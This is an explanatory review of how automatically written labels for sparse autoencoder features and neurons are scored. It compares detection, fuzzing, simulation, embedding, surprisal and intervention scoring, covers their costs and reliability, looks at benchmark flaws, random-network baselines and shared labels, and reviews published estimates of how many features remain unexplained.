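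Surprisal scoring measures whether the label makes a passage easier to predict. A base model (one trained only to continue text) calculates the probability of the passage after reading the label and again after reading a stand-in label, "Various unrelated sentences". The fit is the difference in log probability:

$$q_{\text{sur}}(x) = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde{z})$$

where $\tilde{z}$ is the stand-in. If the label is good, it should help more with activating passages than with others. But a label about a single word can help with only a few of a passage's tokens, and that benefit may be small compared with the random variation in the rest. Paulo and colleagues believe that their set-up for this method could be improved.

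### Intervention scoring

The methods described so far test whether a label predicts when a feature is active. Intervention scoring tests whether a label describes what the feature does to the model's output, so Paulo and colleagues use separate labels for it. The explainer receives ten prompts and the next tokens that become most likely when the feature is turned up. In an example from its instructions, those tokens are mainly numerals and number words, and the label is "numbers".

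To score the label, the researchers take 30 other prompts and cut each one off at the first token that activates the feature. The model continues each prompt twice, by up to eight tokens. In one of the two continuations, the researchers add the feature's direction to the model's activations from the last prompt token onward. A scorer then reads each text, followed by the statement that the passage contains "an amplified amount of" something, and calculates the probability that the label comes next. The score is the average rise in the label's log probability:

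$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i \sim G_I(x)}\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g \sim G(x)}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]\Big]$$

In this formula, $x$ is a prompt, $i$ is a text written with the intervention and $g$ is one written without it. $G_I(x)$ and $G(x)$ are the distributions of texts the model might write in each case. If the label's probability rises from 0.1% to 1%, for example, the difference is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3.

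A strong enough intervention would make the model write the same words every time. That would be easy to describe but would reveal little about the feature's normal role, so the method compares labels only at equal intervention strength. It defines strength as the average KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the model's normal and altered predictions:

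$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_I(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

For each feature, the researchers adjust the intervention until $\sigma$ is within about 10% of a target.

Intervention scores were higher for features of trained SAEs than for those of a random SAE, and higher for correct labels than for labels shuffled between features, so they do at least partly measure how well a label matches a feature's effect. Scores were higher in later layers, probably because they are closer to the output. Some features with low fuzzing scores had high intervention scores.

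A high intervention score doesn't show that anyone knows when the feature is active. The method would also miss effects that take more than eight tokens to appear. The score has no fixed maximum, so a cut-off chosen for detection or fuzzing can't be used for it.

### What scoring costs

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each.

| Method | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 3.1 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
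|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Embedding scoring needs about 4,000 input tokens per feature and costs around $50 per 100,000 features.

All-at-once simulation needs the probabilities that the scorer assigns to tokens in its own prompt. Companies that sell access to the leading closed models don't provide these, so researchers using such a model have to simulate token by token. Claude also simulates better than Llama, while the two are about equally good at detection and fuzzing. A realistic comparison may therefore be between fuzzing with Llama, which costs $676, and simulation with Claude, which costs $219,100, more than 300 times as much.

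Even with detection, scoring a million features with Llama would cost about $5,900 at these prices, compared with about $200 for writing the labels. This gives researchers a reason to score only a sample of features or use fewer passages, both of which make the results less certain.

### Agreement between methods and with people

Paulo and colleagues scored the same 800 labels with five methods. They also had people rate 81 of the labels on about 700 passages, with at least five passages per label. The raters used a four-point scale from "not related to the text" to "describes the activation of the tokens". The table gives the Spearman correlations.

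| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Detection | – | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Simulation | | – | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Embedding | | | – | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | | | | – | 0.34 |

Fuzzing and simulation agree closely because both depend on finding the right tokens. Detection, embedding and surprisal depend more on recognizing the right kind of passage, and they agree fairly well with one another. Simulation and surprisal are so weakly correlated that a label's rank on one is almost no help in predicting its rank on the other.

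Fuzzing has the highest correlation with human ratings, at 0.69. With only 81 labels, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.55 to 0.79, so fuzzing's lead over simulation and detection could be due to chance. Its lead over embedding and surprisal is more convincing.

The human ratings are an imperfect standard too. Raters judge how well a label describes the active tokens in a passage, which is close to what fuzzing tests. Their scale has no option for marking a label that would also fit many passages where the feature is inactive, so high agreement with their ratings is weak evidence that a method can catch labels that are too broad.

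Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one scoring method where possible, partly because differences between the scores can help identify what is wrong with a label. For example, a high fuzzing score with a low detection score suggests that the label lacks context. Embedding scoring takes little compute, so it can be used first to separate clearly bad labels from the rest.

### How scores depend on the scorer and the sample

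A smaller scorer gives lower scores to the same labels. The median detection score was 0.70 with Llama 3.1 8B, 0.74 with the 70B version and 0.72 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the same order, the medians were 0.70, 0.76 and 0.76 for fuzzing, and 0.26, 0.29 and 0.33 for simulation, which is a harder task. In Chen's results with OpenAI's labels, the average simulation score was 0.125 with Llama 3.1 8B, 0.160 with GPT-4 and 0.197 with Jev.

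These differences affect which labels pass when a study uses a cut-off. With a detection cut-off of 0.70, about half of these labels would fail with the 8B scorer, and fewer would fail with the 70B one. EleutherAI found that scores from larger and smaller scorers correlate, so researchers could in principle convert one scale to the other.

Random labels can pass a very low cut-off. Their median detection score is 0.51, as expected, but a quarter of them score 0.58 or higher. A score of 0.6 for a single feature is therefore only slight evidence that its label is right.

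Scores can also change a great deal when researchers repeat the procedure with different text. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly while changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation coefficient:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

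where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance between repeated scores of one feature. A value of 1 means that each feature gets the same score every time. Near 0, two scores of the same feature are no more alike than scores of two different features. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. By the usual convention, anything under 0.5 is poor. Each cell gives the result for the small model Pythia-160M first and then for Apertus-8B.

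| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of activating examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Detection is the most consistent scoring method overall. Fuzzing scores change even when a label is only reworded, which is a concern for a method meant to test the label's meaning. This result is somewhat at odds with the good agreement between fuzzing and human raters.

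Score changes between random draws of examples are the most worrying, because the choice of examples is arbitrary. For simulation and detection, the ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Average scores barely changed, so readers of a paper that reports only averages would not see the problem. Differences between text collections are less clearly a problem, since a feature for computer code may really have a clearer pattern on GitHub than on Wikipedia. But scores were also inconsistent between two collections of general web text.

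These figures come from two models and one scorer, with about 250 features per experiment. The study calculated detection as an AUC, comparing the strongest activating examples with random text, so its results may not apply exactly to the balanced accuracy that Paulo and colleagues use. Their 200 passages per feature should reduce the variation between draws, though van der Ben and colleagues did not test this. It would still be sensible to score a feature on several draws before calling it unexplained.

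### The SAEBench score

Many papers from 2025 and 2026 report the version of detection in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing whole SAEs. This version is one of the benchmark's eight measures and takes about nine minutes per SAE on a single graphics card.

The benchmark runs 2 million tokens of the Pile through the model and samples 1,000 features that are not dead. For each feature, it then collects 29 windows of 21 tokens, according to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Twelve contain the feature's strongest activations, seven come from a sample that favors stronger activations, and ten are random.

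GPT-4o mini writes a label from ten of the strongest windows and five of the weighted sample, with the active tokens marked. It then receives the label and the other 14 windows in random order, without marks, and lists the ones it expects to activate the feature, or answers "None". A window counts as activating if the feature exceeds 1% of its maximum activation on any token. The score is the share of correct answers:

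$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{14}\sum_{m=1}^{14}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m]$$

where $y_m$ is 1 if window $m$ activates the feature and 0 if not, and $\hat{y}_m$ is the model's answer. The SAE's score is the average over its features.

SAEBench reports ordinary accuracy, so its scores depend on the balance of the test set. Ten of the 14 windows are random and will seldom activate a sparse feature. Answering "None" every time would score 10/14, or about 0.71, but only 0.5 in balanced accuracy. An SAE with an average of 0.85 is only about halfway between that 0.71 baseline and a perfect score. Paulo and colleagues' median of 0.74 is well above guessing because it is balanced accuracy, but the same score on SAEBench would be close to the baseline.

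The score for a single feature is also coarse, because each window changes it by 0.07 and only four windows test whether the label can be used to recognize activity. This matters less for an average over 1,000 features, which is what the benchmark is for, but a single feature's score would be a poor basis for deciding whether that feature is explained.

Even average scores have limited value for choosing between types of SAE. Karvonen and colleagues found that scores generally rise with dictionary size, but note that automated scores of this kind have often failed to distinguish SAE designs. Sampling noise may be one reason. In repeated tests by van der Ben and colleagues, the random draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia-160M, and the SAE's design for less than 7%.

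Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs with higher SAEBench scores are also better for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to a model's activations to make the model write about a chosen concept. Across 90 SAEs for three models, the Kendall rank correlation was 0.298. In a random pair of these SAEs, the one with the higher score is also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A weak link makes sense because steering depends on what a feature does to the output, while the SAEBench score depends only on when the feature is active.

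## Why a label can score well and say little

A label can score well without providing much information about its feature. The scorer may be able to infer the answers from how researchers built the test. The label may be so broad that it fits far more text than the feature responds to. The score may reflect patterns in ordinary text that even an untrained network preserves. A correct label may also fit dozens of other features just as well.

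### Test items that give away the answer

Chen looked for clues that would let a scorer pass a test without using the label. The main experiment used Neuronpedia's stored results from 1,001 fuzzing runs on 500 random features of GPT-2 small. Each run tested a label on 20 activating passages and 5 others.

Neuronpedia cut the activating passages to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, which falls on the middle token in 91.3% of them. The marks therefore almost always include the middle token in activating passages and almost never do in the others. A rule that accepts a passage whenever its middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models, which had read the labels, averaged 0.838.

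The size of this gap is uncertain because Neuronpedia did not store the marks. Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code but had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used, and the version affects where the marks fall in non-activating passages. If those positions were random, the rule would score 0.880 and still be ahead on average, but it would win on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance.

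Another rule avoids this difficulty because it only counts the marks. In activating passages, the pipeline marks only tokens with at least 30% of the passage's maximum activation. It bases the number of marks in non-activating passages on the average number of tokens with any activation. Non-activating passages therefore have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9, and the rule based on this difference scored 0.969.

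Chen found similar clues in other test sets. The fuzzing scores below are balanced accuracies, and the simulation scores are correlations.

| Test | Rule that doesn't use the label | Rule's score | Language model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Accept if the middle token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Accept unless the number of marks is the one used for non-activating passages | 0.969 | 0.838 |
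| Fuzzing, Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | Same counting rule | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Fuzzing, EleutherAI's current pipeline | Accept if token 25 of 32 has no mark | 0.978 | – |
| Simulation, OpenAI's GPT-2 neurons | Predict activity throughout the first five passages | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The Gemma result comes from only 12 features. The simulation rule works because OpenAI's files list each neuron's five strongest passages first. GPT-4 was not given that order, so it cannot have used this clue. SAEBench shows its passages without marks, so the fuzzing rules don't apply to it.

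Language models also show little sign of using the middle-token clue. For each of three scorers, Chen found 16 passages where the clue points to the wrong answer. In 11, the feature was active but the middle token had no mark, and each scorer accepted 9 or 10. In the other 5, the middle token had a mark but the feature was inactive, and each scorer rejected all 5. It is less clear whether the scorers use the number of marks. They did better on features where the counting rule also did better, but those features may be easier to label.

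The clues are a bigger risk when researchers train scorers on such data. Chen trained a small model on the stored passages to predict which tokens activate a feature. Given the labels, it scored 0.526 on new features, while the same kind of model trained without labels scored 0.438. On passages without the position clue, the score of the model trained with labels fell to 0.193.

Chen tested whether the position clue changes which features look best by comparing the Jev model's simulation scores for 49 features on the stored passages and on new ones without the clue. The average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but the features stayed in a fairly similar order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.732. The study therefore does not show that the clue reorders features, but it could have missed a moderate effect. On made-up scores, the same test began to detect reordering only when the clue had a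 weight of about 0.6 in the score.

This is mildly reassuring for someone who only wants to rank features, but with a fixed cut-off, a feature that passes on the stored passages might fail on the new ones. The new passages were also longer and had a different mix of activating and random text, so the clue may explain only part of the drop.

The position clue is easy to remove. Chen cut the new passages from ordinary web text so that the feature's peak could fall anywhere in a 64-token window. The best rule that always predicts activity at the same position then scored only 0.015.

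Removing the clues in the marks takes a different construction. Suppose $P_+$ is the distribution of marks in activating passages and $P_-$ is the distribution in the others. Chen shows that any rule $g$ that uses only the marks has a balanced accuracy of at most

$$\text{BA}(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)\big)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Researchers could make them identical by giving each non-activating passage the marks of a randomly chosen activating passage of the same length. Every such rule would then score 0.5, the same as guessing. Chen worked this out but did not build a test set this way.

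Shuffling the labels, so that the scorer gets another feature's label, tests whether the scorer uses them, and it works with any test set. On the new passages, shuffling lowered Jev's average from 0.331 to 0.013 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.194 to 0.019, so both models were using the labels.

Chen also recommends reporting the best label-free rule beside every score, and treating a score as evidence about the label only if it beats that rule. This seems too strict in some cases. On OpenAI's neurons, Jev scored 0.197 with the right labels and 0.017 with shuffled ones, so the labels clearly helped, even though the label-free rule based on passage order scored higher, at 0.227. The baseline is more useful as a warning against judging a label by its absolute score, since a score of 0.2 on that test set could come from a good label or from no label at all.

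### Labels that are too broad

Even a scorer that relies entirely on the label can overrate it. Simulation, for example, overrates the label "stop" for a neuron that fires only in phrases such as "don't stop". The example comes from OpenAI's GPT-2 study by Bills and colleagues, who noticed that their labels were too broad.

The label "stop" has high recall because it covers most of the text that activates the neuron, but low precision because most of the text it covers does not activate the neuron. EleutherAI also describes the opposite mistake, where the label "'stop' after 'don't'" would have high precision but would miss "won't stop".

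*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* shows how the choice of measure can hide either mistake. Its example is a neuron that fires on pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. IoU (intersection over union) is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
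| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a neuron fires on all pets and nothing else, the labels "pet" and "animal" both have perfect recall, and "pet" and "dog" both have perfect precision. Only IoU ranks "pet" above both other labels. Perhaps the most common check has been to ask people whether a neuron's strongest examples fit its label, which measures only recall.

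The study turned this into two tests for scoring measures. One makes a correct label too narrow by removing half of the items it covers, and the other makes it too broad by adding items. A good measure should give the altered label a lower score. Of 18 measures, five passed both tests: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. The AUC that Paulo and colleagues use for embedding and surprisal scoring failed. So did the usual practice of computing correlation on a mix of the strongest passages and random ones. Correlation passes on a full dataset, so the weakness of simulation is in the choice of passages.

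Rare features make the problem much worse. Suppose a feature is active in 100 of a million passages, and its label fits those 100 and another 100 where the feature is inactive. Half of the passages that fit the label don't activate the feature. But the label correctly excludes 999,800 of the 999,900 passages where the feature is inactive, so its balanced accuracy over the whole collection is 0.99995.

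Real labels make more mistakes than this. If a feature is active in a fraction $\pi$ of passages, and the scorer accepts a fraction $r$ of activating passages and a fraction $f$ of the others, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

The label in the earlier detection example had 80% recall and a 10% false alarm rate. If its feature were active in one passage in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, precision would fall from 0.8% to 0.08%.

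For half of the accepted passages to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 12,500. A test with 100 random non-activating passages is too small to measure that. Even if the scorer rejects all 100, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3%, which would put precision below 0.3%. Some false alarms come from scorer errors, so low precision doesn't prove that the label is bad.

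Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, expect this failure to become more severe as dictionaries grow and features become more specific. They think measuring precision by simulation with GPT-4 takes too much compute, so they tried explanations that need much less, made of word patterns instead of English. For each of up to 16 activating passages, the method finds the shortest ending that still activates the feature at half strength or more. It then tests which tokens in that ending can change without deactivating the feature, and replaces them with wildcards. For a feature that activates on "don't stop", the pattern should include the negation.

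A computer can check a feature's word patterns against large amounts of text without a language model, which makes precision easy to measure. In two examples from Gao and colleagues, one feature's patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and another's had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. The second feature could still have a meaning despite its low scores, because a list of word patterns can't express an idea that people phrase in many ways.

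Labels in English need another solution, and the most practical one is to choose harder test passages. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) replace random non-activating passages with sentences that resemble the activating ones but leave the feature inactive. For the "don't stop" neuron, one such sentence could describe a bus stopping at a corner. The label "stop" would wrongly predict activity there, so a small test could expose a mistake that random text would rarely reveal.

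Ma and colleagues found that this test exposes biases in existing labeling methods. They also proposed labels made of several components for features with more than one meaning, and an explainer that refines labels step by step through a tree of alternatives. Both improved label quality.

The passages in such a test are deliberately difficult, so the scores don't estimate a label's precision on ordinary text, where close counterexamples may be rare. The scores also depend on how the researchers measure similarity. They are more useful for comparing two labels for the same feature.

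A language model can also search for counterexamples directly. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) do this for features that seem to represent reasoning in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*. They also insert tokens into other text to see whether the tokens alone activate the feature. They are concerned that such features may respond to cues that usually accompany written reasoning rather than to the reasoning itself. Random test passages would seldom show which one a feature responds to, because the two tend to appear together.

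### Labels for networks with random weights

A precise label could still describe something the model never learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) by running the labeling process on networks with random weights. They used five versions of the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

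| Version | What differs from the trained model |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Initial | The weights are those from before training |
| Randomized | Every weight matrix is random noise with the same mean and variance as the trained one |
| Randomized except embeddings | As above, but with the trained input and output vectors for each token |
| Control | The weights are trained, but each token gets a new random input vector every time it appears |

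They trained separate SAEs on each version, for every layer of the smaller models and every second or fourth layer of the larger ones. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activation vectors had dimensions, with 32 features active on each token. They then sampled 100 features per SAE. Llama 3.1 70B labeled these features and scored the labels, mainly by fuzzing, and the scores were expressed as AUCs.

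In the largest model, the scores for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to guessing. Detection gave similar results. In the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that scores differed between a trained one-layer model and a random one. The trained and random versions therefore score most alike in the larger models, which are closer to the ones researchers usually want to understand.

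The control shows that the pipeline doesn't give high scores to everything. Its scores drop when a word no longer has a consistent input vector. In the other versions, "papers" enters the network as the same vector each time, even if that vector is random. The random layers then process it in a fixed way, and an SAE can learn a feature that responds to it.

Heap and colleagues give an example from the fourth layer of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model. The feature's strongest activations are all on "papers", and Llama labels it as the word "papers" in references to written documents. The label is reasonable and should help a scorer find the right tokens. But because the model is untrained, the feature can't be a concept it learned.

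A simple calculation suggests why random layers do so little damage. Suppose an input vector $x$ is a combination of a few active concepts, written as $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists how active each concept is and the columns of $D$ are the concepts' directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

Each concept has a new direction, but the list $z$ is unchanged, so the same few concepts are active and an SAE can still look for them. Real networks also have nonlinear steps. In experiments with artificial data and word vectors, small random networks with such steps sometimes made the data look even sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their results.

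They did find a difference that the scores had missed. For each feature, they calculated how widely its activation is spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation, across its strongest examples, that falls on token $t$. A feature that fires only on "papers" has an entropy $H$ of 0. One that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of $\ln 8$, or about 2.1.

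In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way, so their features mostly responded to one or a few tokens. High entropy alone does not show that a feature is abstract, because a feature that fires on unrelated tokens also has high entropy, and the control had the highest entropy.

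Entropy and score are more informative together. In the random models, features with higher entropy tended to have lower scores. The trained model also had features that were high in both, so their labels correctly described something common to many different words. These features are the best evidence of learned concepts, but an average score gives them no more weight than features for single words.

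Some of the labels from random networks are also very vague. One feature fires on the fragment "lat", and its label begins "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts". Another fires on "Stark" in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", and its label describes people or entities with authority over something. These labels come from a random sample of features and might not have scored well individually, but they were part of the process that produced the high averages.

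The choice of SAE also had little effect on scores. On the one-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues tried an SAE with only twice as many features as the activation vectors had dimensions, and with four features active at a time. It reconstructed the model's activations much less accurately than the standard SAEs did, but its labels scored about the same.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomizes the SAE instead of the language model. SAEs with some parts fixed at random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Intervention scores, by contrast, did separate trained SAEs from a random one.

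Heap and colleagues tested one family of models on one dataset, and they do not claim that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained models. They point to earlier work on chess in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They recommend running the same pipeline on a randomized copy of the model as a routine baseline. This adds considerable work, since it means training and labeling a second SAE, but without a baseline, readers can't tell from an average score how much of the result depends on what the model learned.

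### Labels that many features share

Even if a label is precise and its feature reflects something the model learned, the label may not identify the feature, because other features may have the same label. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls this descriptive collision. It is the reverse of polysemanticity, in which one unit has several meanings.

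McCann analyzed 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that experts had labeled for a study of how features influence one another. The experts used only 235 distinct labels, an average of about three features per label. They used "plural nouns" 101 times, for features from 18 places in the two models. About 82% of features shared a label with another feature, and the 20 most common labels covered half of the features.

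The amount of information a label gives about which feature it belongs to is

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

where $N$ is the number of features and $n_a$ is the number with label $a$. Identifying one of 722 features takes 9.50 bits. The labels supply 6.65 bits, or 70%. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to having about seven equally likely candidates left after reading the label. "Plural nouns" alone accounts for 0.93 of the missing bits, almost a third.

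These figures probably overstate the problem for a typical dictionary. Nearly all of the 15 most common labels concern grammatical number or gender, so the experts seem to have studied many closely related features. A random sample would be more varied. Also, many of the shared labels belong to features in different layers, so someone who knows the layer as well as the label has fewer candidates to choose from. McCann accepts that some repetition may be real, for example if a model represents the same concept in several layers.

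But some features in a single place in one model share a label, so knowing the layer doesn't help tell them apart. Ten features there have the label "she", and nine have "promotes plural verb forms". Counting "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) as different labels also makes the overlap in meaning look smaller than it is.

The experts often knew more than their short labels conveyed. Their notes describe various "plural nouns" features as active in algebra, in scientific text or in several languages, or as predicting the words "are" and "were", but the labels omit these differences.

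Standard scoring tests one feature at a time, so it cannot detect when a label fits many features equally well. Two features with the same label get the same score if they are active in the same test passages, and similar scores if their activity is similar. A detection score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would mean that the label predicts when that feature fires, but it might predict 100 other features equally well.

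McCann's proposed solution, discrimination scoring, compares each feature with its closest neighbors. It first finds the $k$ features whose activity overlaps most with that of feature $f$. The measure of overlap is the number of passages that activate both features, divided by the number that activate at least one. For each neighbor $g$, the method then picks pairs of passages. In each pair, $t^+$ activates $f$ but not $g$, and $t^-$ activates $g$ but not $f$. A scorer reads $f$'s label, $E(f)$, and estimates the probability $J$ that each passage activates the feature. The score is the share of pairs in which it gives $t^+$ the higher probability:

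$$S_{\text{disc}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g}\Pr\big[J(t^+, E(f)) > J(t^-, E(f))\big]$$

Suppose $f$ fires on plural nouns in algebra and $g$ on plural nouns in news reports. The label "plural nouns" fits both passages in every pair, so its score will be at chance, about 0.5. The label "plural nouns in algebra" should score close to 1 for $f$. With eight neighbors and four pairs per neighbor, each feature needs 32 comparisons.

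EleutherAI tried a similar method in 2024, taking counterexamples from features with similar directions in the SAE's decoder. It left the results in an appendix because the method did not properly account for features that fire together. McCann's version avoids this problem by using only passages in which exactly one of the two features is active.

An alternative in the same paper divides a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. This needs no further calls to a language model, but it is too crude to be much use. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would become 0.009, even though the label is true of every feature that has it. An explainer could also avoid the penalty by changing a word without making the label more specific.

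McCann did not test either score with a language model or measure how often machine-written labels coincide. McCann expects machine-written labels to coincide more often than the experts' labels do, because automated explainers see fewer examples and aim for scores that don't reward specificity. That is plausible for shared meanings but less so for identical wording, because the experts' labels average three words, while Llama's labels in the experiments by Heap and colleagues often run to 20 or more. Two long labels can easily differ in wording and still fit the same passages, so counting exact matches would miss much of the overlap. Discrimination scoring would be the better test.

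## How many features count as unexplained

Published estimates of the share of neurons or features without a good explanation run from about 2% to more than 99%. Much of that range comes from differences in what researchers count, how they test it and where they set the cut-off.

### The neuron counts of 2023 and 2026

In 2023, OpenAI found labels that scored at least 0.8 in simulation for just over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons. By that standard, about 99.7% of the neurons were unexplained. Cammarata, who started the project, says the project explained about 1.7% of neurons by the most generous measure. Also in 2023, Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in a small one-layer model by hand on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

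In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B published in October 2026, Cammarata found almost the reverse, with roughly 90% of neuron poles having one main job. About 7% had two related jobs, and Cammarata did not yet understand the other 2% to 4%. The share of poles that count as unexplained is therefore about 10% if an explained pole must have a single job, but only 2% to 4% if someone just has to understand it.

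Cammarata also went back to GPT-2 XL and, according to Hindustan Times, found that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. This is probably the most informative of the new figures, because the 1.7% figure from 2023 came from the same network. The network has not changed since then, and sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so the increase must come from better tools, more effort per neuron or a looser definition of success.

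It is hard to say how much each of these contributed because, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out, the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. The 2023 study tested whether GPT-4 could predict a neuron's activation on every token from one short label, while the 2026 study tested whether the neuron's activations have a common theme. A neuron can easily have a theme and still be hard to predict. For example, one neuron in Cammarata's essay responds mainly to the Titanic, but it also activates more weakly on other voyages, steam engines and technologies of the period. The label "the Titanic" would miss much of this weaker activity.

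Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on choices like these, including the threshold for counting weak activations and what counts as a single thing, such as whether similar idioms in two languages are one concept. When Cammarata examined smaller samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures.

Counting poles instead of neurons also tends to raise the share. A neuron that responds to one subject with positive activations and to an unrelated subject with negative ones counts as one polysemantic neuron, but as two poles that each respond to a single subject.

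The share of unexplained features may also depend on the model, but the evidence conflicts. OpenAI found that its method worked poorly for larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain. Cammarata argues that larger models learn narrower neurons that are easier to recognize. The 70% for GPT-2 XL and 90% for Qwen3-32B support Cammarata's view only weakly, because one figure is for neurons and the other is for poles.

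Anthropic's November 2026 neuron study, by Shone and Dunlap, instead measures how often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the output at once. This happened in about 1% or less of the sampled cases, where each case is one neuron on one occasion. A neuron that adds a first name in one case and a cooking term in the next would not count toward that figure, because it adds only one concept each time. The result is encouraging for anyone trying to interpret what a neuron is doing at a given moment, but it does not mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning.

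Other studies report an average, so readers can't tell what share of features is unexplained. Tigges and colleagues had agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and a judge model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That average could mean that every description is about 95% accurate, or that 90% are perfect and the other 10% are no better than guessing.

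### Published shares side by side

Fewer studies report comparable shares for SAE features. One that does is *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026), which examines an SAE for Boltz-1, an open model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Proteins are chains of amino acids, so an activating example is a stretch of 33 amino acids instead of a passage of text.

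Their main test gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 four stretches where the feature fires and one "intruder" taken from somewhere else, and Claude has to pick out the intruder. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Each feature gets 24 to 54 trials. The test doesn't use a label, so a feature fails because Claude couldn't recognize a pattern, not because its label is poor.

The table lists these results alongside the neuron counts and the SAE feature inspections by Meng and colleagues and by Parkhamchuk and Payne.

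| Source | Model | Unit | Scoring method | Cut-off | Excluded beforehand | Share failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-2 XL | Neuron | Simulation by GPT-4 | Score of at least 0.8 | None | 99.7% |
| Hindustan Times, on Cammarata | GPT-2 XL | Neuron | Review with AI tools | One main meaning | None reported (random sample of 500) | About 30% |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | Neuron pole | Audit with AI tools | One main job | Some weak activations | About 10% |
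| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | Neuron pole | Audit with AI tools | Understood | Some weak activations | 2–4% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Boltz-1 | SAE feature | Intruder test | Accuracy of at least 0.5 | Very rare, frequent and duplicate features | 88% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Boltz-1 | SAE feature | Intruder test | Better than guessing (p < 0.05) | Same | 57% |
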